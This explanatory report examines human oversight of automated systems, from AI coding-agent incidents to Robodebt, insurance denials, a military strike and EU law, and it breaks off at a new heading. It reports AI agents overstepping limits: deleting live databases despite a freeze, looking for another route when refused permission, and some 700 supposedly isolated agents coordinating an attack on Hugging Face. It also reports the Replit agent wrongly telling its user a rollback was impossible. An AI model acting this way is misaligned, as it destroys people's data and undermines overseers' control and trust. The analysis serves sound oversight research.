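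Suppose 1,000 changes each contain one error, and two automated checks each miss 10% of the errors. If the misses are unrelated, about 10 errors get past both checks. If both checks miss the same errors, 100 get through, and the second check catches nothing that the first missed. The overlap between two Claude models' misses is probably somewhere in between, but a company can't calculate it from their separate catch rates. It would have to plant errors and count how many get past both.

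Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier may help. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on cases of overstepping when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Hiding the explanations stops the agent from arguing for its mistake, but it doesn't give the classifier different knowledge or assumptions.

The test with 1,053 people can't measure this problem, because someone had inserted the dangerous commands; they were not Claude's own mistakes. A set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, collected by Anthropic, comes closer. An earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so it may be no worse than the 11% in the larger test. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action, so a person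 had already caught them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", which did not give it permission to overwrite the history of shared code. Claude had probably misread the request in the same way. The user would have known what they meant, and could have said so if Claude had shown them a plan first.

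## What do software incidents show about missing or weak human checks?

When an AI agent damages a live system, the right fix depends on what happened to the human checkpoint. There may have been no approval step, the agent's permissions may have let it bypass one, or a person may have approved the agent's mistake or acted on it. Adding an approval step could help if there was none. It would do little if the agent can act without waiting for approval, and a person who approved a bad command might well approve it again.

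### Nobody had to approve

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without permission. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

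Nothing enforced Lemkin's instruction, although it looked like a checkpoint. The agent could reach the live data directly, and Replit's software did not hold the deletion until Lemkin replied. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and recovered it. Someone who hears about the damage only from the agent that caused it might give up on a repair that would have worked.

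Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation protects customers' data without requiring anyone to read more prompts, because an agent that mistakenly deletes a test database does little damage.

A missing check can also let losses build up slowly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that a failed AI coding project at Amazon cost $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. If the spending was even, at roughly $12,000 a day, a manager who had to approve each month's budget could have stopped the project after about a fifth of the loss.

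### Permissions that went round the checkpoint

Amazon was pressing its engineers to use AI well before its best-known incidents, and it launched its own coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a memo promoting Kiro over rival tools, signed by senior vice presidents Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. These rules were about who does the work and, on paper, did not change who approves it.

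In mid-December, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in mainland China.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the disruption extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted the company about it. It also said any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

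The broad permissions explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why nobody refused it. An approval prompt lets a person refuse a command that the permissions allow, so either someone approved the deletion or Kiro was running without prompts. A senior AWS employee, whose account GeekWire repeats, said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, which fits the second possibility better. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

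The Financial Times reported that AI tools were involved in at least two AWS disruptions. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS disruption entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, and an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. However, in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security describes very similar behavior as a tendency of agents. An agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if told it lacks permission, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. Brandwine was not discussing the December outage, but if this tendency is common, excess permissions are more dangerous with an agent than with an engineer who would hesitate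 before deleting a live system.

Brandwine says, without giving figures, that agents do much better when told why an action is forbidden, for example because it would disrupt a live service. Given Lemkin's experience, it would be unwise to rely on a written explanation without also limiting what the agent can do.

After the December incident, Amazon added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". This probably means that a colleague must check who gets access to live systems, not every command they run. This human checkpoint suits the error Amazon described, because a second person might have noticed that the employee's permissions were too broad. Amazon said it added the safeguards because it learns from every incident, not because this one had a big impact.

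Agents can also bypass restrictions that engineers thought were secure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A person approving one agent's commands one by one could easily have missed that hundreds were cooperating. Someone would have had to watch for messages between agents to notice, and engineers who trust the isolation have little reason to do that.

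### A person was there and went along with it

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs free data courses under the name DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The job relied on Terraform, which creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a stored record of what exists. Grigorev had changed computers and the record was missing, so the agent started duplicating existing infrastructure. He noticed and stopped it.

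To clean up the duplicates, Grigorev gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The archive contained the record for the live course platform, and the agent loaded it. The agent then proposed having Terraform destroy everything in the record. Grigorev thought this was logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and let the agent go ahead. The command deleted the course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. AWS recovered the data about a day later.

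Grigorev had been paying attention and had already caught one mistake. The proposed command would have been reasonable if the record had listed only the duplicates. To refuse it, Grigorev needed to know which record the agent had loaded, and the command did not show that. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have been more useful than a second request for approval.

Amazon's retail outages were much larger. On 2 March 2026, the shopping site began showing wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity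 incidents in one week.

Amazon called its retail engineers to a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a recent "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure did widespread damage. Among other factors, the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established. Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the later one.

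Amazon rejected much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if the AI wrote no code. Amazon also counted outages from one week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. The accounts do conflict over the sign-off rule. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then narrowed or dropped, but The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and other coverage presented it as already in force.

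Amazon also said that the cause of the one AI-related incident "was unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The engineer made a commission error, as the students in the flight simulator did. Amazon is right that the wiki was out of date, and an engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake. But that engineer might also have noticed the page's age, which is easy to miss when an AI tool passes on only the conclusion.

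The AI tool in this case only gave advice, so nothing could happen unless the engineer acted on it. The engineer had as much control as any approval rule gives a person, and the error still reached customers. Amazon said its systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Limiting that spread would help no matter who makes the next mistake, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

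### Amazon's 90-day reset

After the outages, Amazon reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, says engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Treadwell described the aim as "controlled friction".

The reset applied to changes to critical systems, whether or not AI had helped make them, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial that it had introduced approval rules for engineers who use AI. It also put the checks where mistakes do serious damage, and engineers didn't have to decide how much help from a chatbot makes a change "AI-assisted".

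The reset might not need to achieve much to pay for itself. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of the 335 systems has ten changes a week, and the extra review costs $100 per change, including the delay. The reset would then cost about $4.4 million over 13 weeks. If Amazon loses $5 on each lost order, an outage like the one on 5 March costs $31.5 million. The reset would be worthwhile if it had at least a one in seven chance of preventing one such outage. The required chance would be higher if many shoppers placed their orders later.

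AI may not have been the main problem. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes that the cuts caused more outages. If the engineers are right, a second review could worsen the staff shortage, because it takes time from people already dealing with incidents.

Amazon kept pushing for AI during the reset. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) describes an internal document, reported in April, with a goal for 80% of the teams it tracks to adopt "AI-native" practices. About 60% had done so by February. Amazon expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold that year. If such a team worked on checkout, its reviewers could have ten times as many changes to read, and each change would need two reviews.

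In May, Amazon closed an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by their AI use. Amazon said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose, but employees told 404 Media that it was easy to cheat and encouraged waste. One employee admitted cheating after managers complained about too little AI use. When employees use AI just to meet a target like this, reviewers may have to read work that nobody needed.

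The 90 days would have ended in June. Public reports don't establish whether Amazon kept the double reviews, or whether outages became rarer while the reviews were in force. Also in June, Brandwine argued publicly against relying on people to approve agents' actions. He said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

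Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. That person may first hear of the script after the outage, so this accountability is not a checkpoint. Amazon also limits each agent's access and prohibits some destructive actions. These limits apply before the damage, and they address the December failure more directly than accountability does.

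His argument doesn't necessarily contradict the reset. People could be bad at reading two hundred prompts from an agent but still useful when reviewing one change to the checkout system. The results of the reset would be good evidence on that question, if Amazon published them.

By October, Amazon was telling its engineers that they could decline to use AI for some tasks. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, still expected AI to be "at the center of software engineering practice". Terkowitz called measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but defended using them carefully because they had correlated well with results. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, the memo told engineers that if their work does not benefit from AI, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that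 they should document why and take it to their manager.

Engineers who want to work without AI therefore still have to justify it, but they have less to prove than under Shopify's memo. They have to explain where current tools don't help them, but don't have to show that AI cannot do the job. The guidance concerns how engineers work, so it doesn't specify how many people must approve a change to the payment system.

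### How much can incidents prove?

Incident reports almost never include how often the same kind of work went well. Amazon had four severe incidents in a week, but it has not said how many changes it made that week. Going by the British review of technology changes, the average firm had about 11 incidents a week in 2019, before coding agents existed. Most were presumably much milder than a six-hour outage at Amazon, so incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing both the number of changes and how severe the incidents were.

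The share of incidents that involve AI can also mislead. If engineers use AI for 60% of their changes, about 60% of outages should follow AI-assisted changes even if AI makes no difference to the risk. A company could then truthfully report a trend of AI-related incidents as AI use grows. Amazon's defence that only one of four outages involved AI is weak evidence too, because four outages are too few to show whether AI raised the risk. If AI had assisted 60% of Amazon's changes without affecting the risk, there would still be about an 18% chance that no more than one of the four outages involved AI.

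Outages that didn't involve AI agents provide the missing comparison, but they get less attention as evidence about automation. Engadget notes that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. That outage did far more damage than the one involving Kiro, but a review of only AI agent incidents would leave it out.

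Companies also control most of the record. Amazon investigated its own outages while selling Kiro to customers, so it had a commercial reason to blame the engineer. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, complained that Amazon was putting more effort into defending AI's reputation than its engineers'. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times may also have had reasons to blame AI, since they faced layoffs and pressure to use it. Neither side released the logs that would show what Kiro requested and whether anyone approved it.

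Lemkin and Grigorev described their losses publicly, which makes their cases easier to follow. But both were working on fairly small projects and could decide for themselves what to disclose. A bank with a similar loss would have to consider lawyers and regulators before disclosing it.

Collections of incidents, such as the one in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, can show which failures recur, but not whether automatic approval is riskier per action. Automatic approval could appear in many incidents just because many people use it.

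Meta's data on RADAR, its system for merging low-risk code, come closer to a real incident rate because they include hundreds of thousands of changes that caused no trouble, although Meta had selected those changes for being safe. To measure what human review adds, Meta would have to randomly assign similar changes to be reviewed by an engineer or merged without human review.

Some teams now use their incident record to decide how much review to keep. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team looks for the minimum amount of human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". Reverts, where engineers undo a change, are frequent enough to give an early warning. The target is sensible for common mistakes but works less well for rare disasters.

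Suppose a team at the payments company makes 1,000 changes a month, one in 2,000 changes contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches 40% of these errors. Over six months, the team should expect about two serious errors to get through with the reviewer and three without. If the team removes the reviewer, there is about a 42% chance that two or fewer will get through in the next six months, and the team may then conclude that the review made no difference.

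## What happens when people are taken out of decisions about benefits, health care and force?

Amazon lost orders during its outages, so it had an immediate reason to add checks. But an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money, and a government that demands payment of a debt nobody owes may receive it. The person who loses out usually has to notice the mistake and complain before anyone in the organisation looks at the case.

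### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme used simple software, not modern AI, to compare two sets of records and do some division. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. Robodebt relied on income averaging, which spread the tax office's figure evenly over the year and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

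Suppose someone has no work from July to December, correctly reports no income, and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. They then find a job and earn A$26,000 by the end of June. Averaging treats this as A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,525, even though the person owes nothing.

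Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* points out that the department had used algorithms to match welfare and tax records for years before Robodebt, but staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the software wrote to the recipient. If the recipient did not reply or could not supply the details, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, usually without an officer examining the case. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

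Recipients now carried the burden of proof. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café job six years earlier. They could ask the café for those records, but only the department had the legal power to demand them.

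Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It estimated that the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it brought in.

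Some recipients appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in place for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions. The second tier did, but the department did not challenge the first tier's decisions there, so the next recipient had little chance of learning that others had won the same argument.

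Keeping officers in the process would probably have stopped many false debts, because an officer with payslips can see when someone started work. But it might not have stopped the policy, because human checkpoints have little effect if the people in charge can ignore the results. Officials went ahead with averaging even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not fit the law.

### From review to appeal

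When an organisation removes the person who reviews a decision before it takes effect, the next human checkpoint is often the appeal. This shifts the burden from the organisation, which no longer has to show that it looked at the case properly, to the affected person, who has to show that the case deserves a human's attention, usually by a deadline and while living with the consequences.

Suppose an insurer's software produces 1,000 wrongful denials. A reviewer who catches 30% of them corrects 300 before any patient receives a letter. If the insurer drops the reviewer and relies on appeals, it corrects eight, assuming 1% of patients appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed. At that success rate, 375 of the 1,000 patients would have to appeal to match this fairly weak reviewer.

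Appeal rates vary widely between types of health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. KFF also found that customers with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

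| Check | Share reviewed or appealed | Share of those corrected | Corrected per 1,000 wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer before the decision (example) | 100% | 30% | 300 |
| Appeal (example) | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| Appeal at Medicare Advantage rates | 11.7% | 81.7% | 96 |
| Appeal at HealthCare.gov rates | Under 1% | 44% | Under 5 |

The last two rows assume that people appeal wrongful denials as often as correct ones, and that insurers overturn both equally often. People with a strong case probably appeal more, so appeals may correct more wrongful denials than these figures suggest. The inspector general of the US health department examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That is 130 per 1,000, not far above the 96 per 1,000 that insurers later overturned. But many appeals succeed because a doctor sends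 in missing paperwork, so the 96 and the 130 may not be the same cases.

The insurer pays for a reviewer on every case but pays for an appeal only when someone files one. If each of the 1,000 wrongful denials in the example saves the insurer $1,000, it keeps $992,000 with appeals alone but about $694,000 with both appeals and the reviewer. Its managers might also take the low number of appeals, ten for every 1,000 wrongful denials, as evidence that the software works.

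### Cigna's quick signatures

A doctor may approve a denial without reviewing the claim. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

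Cigna's PxDx software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on the company's list of those it accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor, who could reject a whole batch without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

These doctors were formally a human checkpoint, since each could have refused to sign, but nobody was likely to read a patient's file until the patient appealed. ProPublica obtained a document in which the company estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, and with the same 80% success rate as before, appeals would correct 40 of 1,000 wrongful denials.

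Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care. That timing limits the harm, but a patient could still face an unexpected bill. The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists' reading of internal records, not a court finding, and by itself it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

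### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth dispute is about how much a prediction influenced clinicians who were still part of the process. Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need this care. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to deny care, in breach of their insurance agreements.

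The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the tool's denials are wrong, because insurers or judges reverse that share of the denials that patients appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, the 90% comes from a tiny group of patients who may have had unusually strong cases, and it can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest. The 0.2% is also far below KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

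According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, journalists at the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician with a 20-day prediction had a margin of about five hours. The clinician could in theory stop a bad decision, but would miss the target by doing so. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, clinicians had much more freedom.

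A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that staff base decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

No court has yet decided who is right. In 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract and bad faith claims continue, partly because patients' plan documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a set of documents that ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes as expansive. By August, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the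 two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth had raised one of its defences too late. The plaintiffs' expert evidence for turning the case into a class action was not due until 14 September.

A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its process. The rise doesn't show that nH Predict caused the denials or that they were wrong. The March order is important because UnitedHealth's internal records could help answer both questions.

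### Medicare's WISeR pilot

A person remains in charge of refusals under WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, hired technology companies to operate the pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Original Medicare, the government-run version, previously paid for most of the services involved without prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Providers must now request this approval or face a review before payment.

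According to Kaizen Automation, an automation vendor, AI can check a request against Medicare's rules and speed up likely approvals, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The software therefore can't wrongly deny care by itself. If it approves care that doesn't meet the rules, the mistake would mostly cost Medicare money.

The payment terms make the safeguard harder to trust. The companies receive a percentage of the savings from reduced spending, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CMS believes this will not encourage denials, because it monitors them and can cut a company's payments if it finds deficiencies. That works only if CMS finds the wrongful denials, including those that nobody appeals.

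Early figures from Washington State show long delays in approvals. A report from Senator Cantwell's office includes data from the University of Washington's medical system, where urgent approvals had taken one day and standard approvals three. Both then took 15 to 20 days, so urgent requests were apparently approved little faster than standard ones. In a survey by the state's hospital association, approvals for procedures that had taken up to about two weeks took four to eight weeks.

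These figures come from hospitals, which have reasons to dislike the programme, and cover only its first few months. They don't show how often reviewers refused care that patients needed or spared them treatment they didn't need. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for about 1,000 pages of CMS records and says they show widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Like incident reports, complaints don't show how common a problem is. The programme may not last. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that a decision by Congress's audit office opened the way to repeal.

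A patient goes without treatment while the request for it is pending. A long delay can therefore have the same effect as a denial, but it gives the patient no decision to appeal.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

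The US military still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

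The old record went into Maven, a military platform built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, although the officials could not explain why.

Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this account and the previous one are both accurate, some staff trusted software to warn them while others ignored the warnings it gave.

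US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and had prepared some targets in advance, so the average doesn't measure the time spent on each target. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace reduced the time for further confirmation. The military had also cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. Central Command, which ran the operation, had reduced its team from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

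The Pentagon was pursuing what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called an "AI-first" strategy in January, but public reports don't show that it abolished human approval of strikes. People seem to have stayed in the process, but with less time and less specialist help. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

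Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Anonymous sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The mistake was in the record before Maven processed it, but staff might have found it if they had built the target list more slowly.

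People briefed on a preliminary military investigation said Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but it had still not published them by 26 November.

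In a September report, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and that it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

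Robodebt's victims could at least get refunds. Nobody can appeal an air strike in time to stop it, so errors have to be caught by checks before launch. A later investigation can only help prevent harm in future strikes.

### Are human decisions any better?

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Human officials can also be slow, inconsistent and biased. A patient who waits three weeks for a clinician may prefer software that gives a sound answer today.

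In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied New York City records and found that an algorithm could probably have outperformed judges at deciding which defendants to jail before trial. Judges there are supposed to consider the risk that a defendant won't return to court. Yet they released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, while jailing others with much lower predicted risk.

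In a simulation, the algorithm could have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. It could achieve gains like these while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. These are estimates, since nobody replaced the judges. They rely on inferences about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and judges may have had reasons that the records did not include.

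If the estimates are even half right, a rule that protected the judge's role by default would have kept thousands of defendants in jail unnecessarily.

Automation might also have helped in Minab. A program could have compared every proposed target with public maps, without tiring, and flagged the school in seconds. Torpey reports that Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies, and that the feature has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. But a flag helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it, and CNN's sources said officials had ignored earlier alerts.

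There is little public evidence that AI has made targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

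Kleinberg and colleagues could check their algorithm's predictions against what released defendants later did. Australia's welfare department could have tested Robodebt similarly before sending any letters. It had years of files in which staff had obtained payslips. It could have averaged the incomes in a few hundred of those files and counted how many of the resulting debts the payslips confirmed.

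## When does the law require a person in the decision?

Few laws require a person to approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. The strictest cover decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or medical treatment. These laws rarely apply to internal business software, however much damage it could do.

### Europe's ban on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person from a decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

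A company can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, so human review may happen only after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not reveal how it weighed her data, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

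If the court had accepted that argument, SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to, because it had made no decision, and the lender would have made a decision it couldn't explain. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

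The judgment depends on how far the software determines the outcome. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. But the judgment doesn't specify how much influence is too much, and a high rate of agreement between the staff and the score can't show whether that limit was crossed. A lender that wanted to show its staff were really deciding would need records of when they departed from the score, and why.

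A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that forbid companies from "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The AEPD also looks at whether the reviewer is free from pressure and has enough time. Its example of too little time is a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or about 21 pages a minute. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, would almost certainly fail this test if European law applied to them.

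Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seemed less keen on the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop it. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that negotiations would follow. The existing rule applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

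### What the EU's AI Act adds

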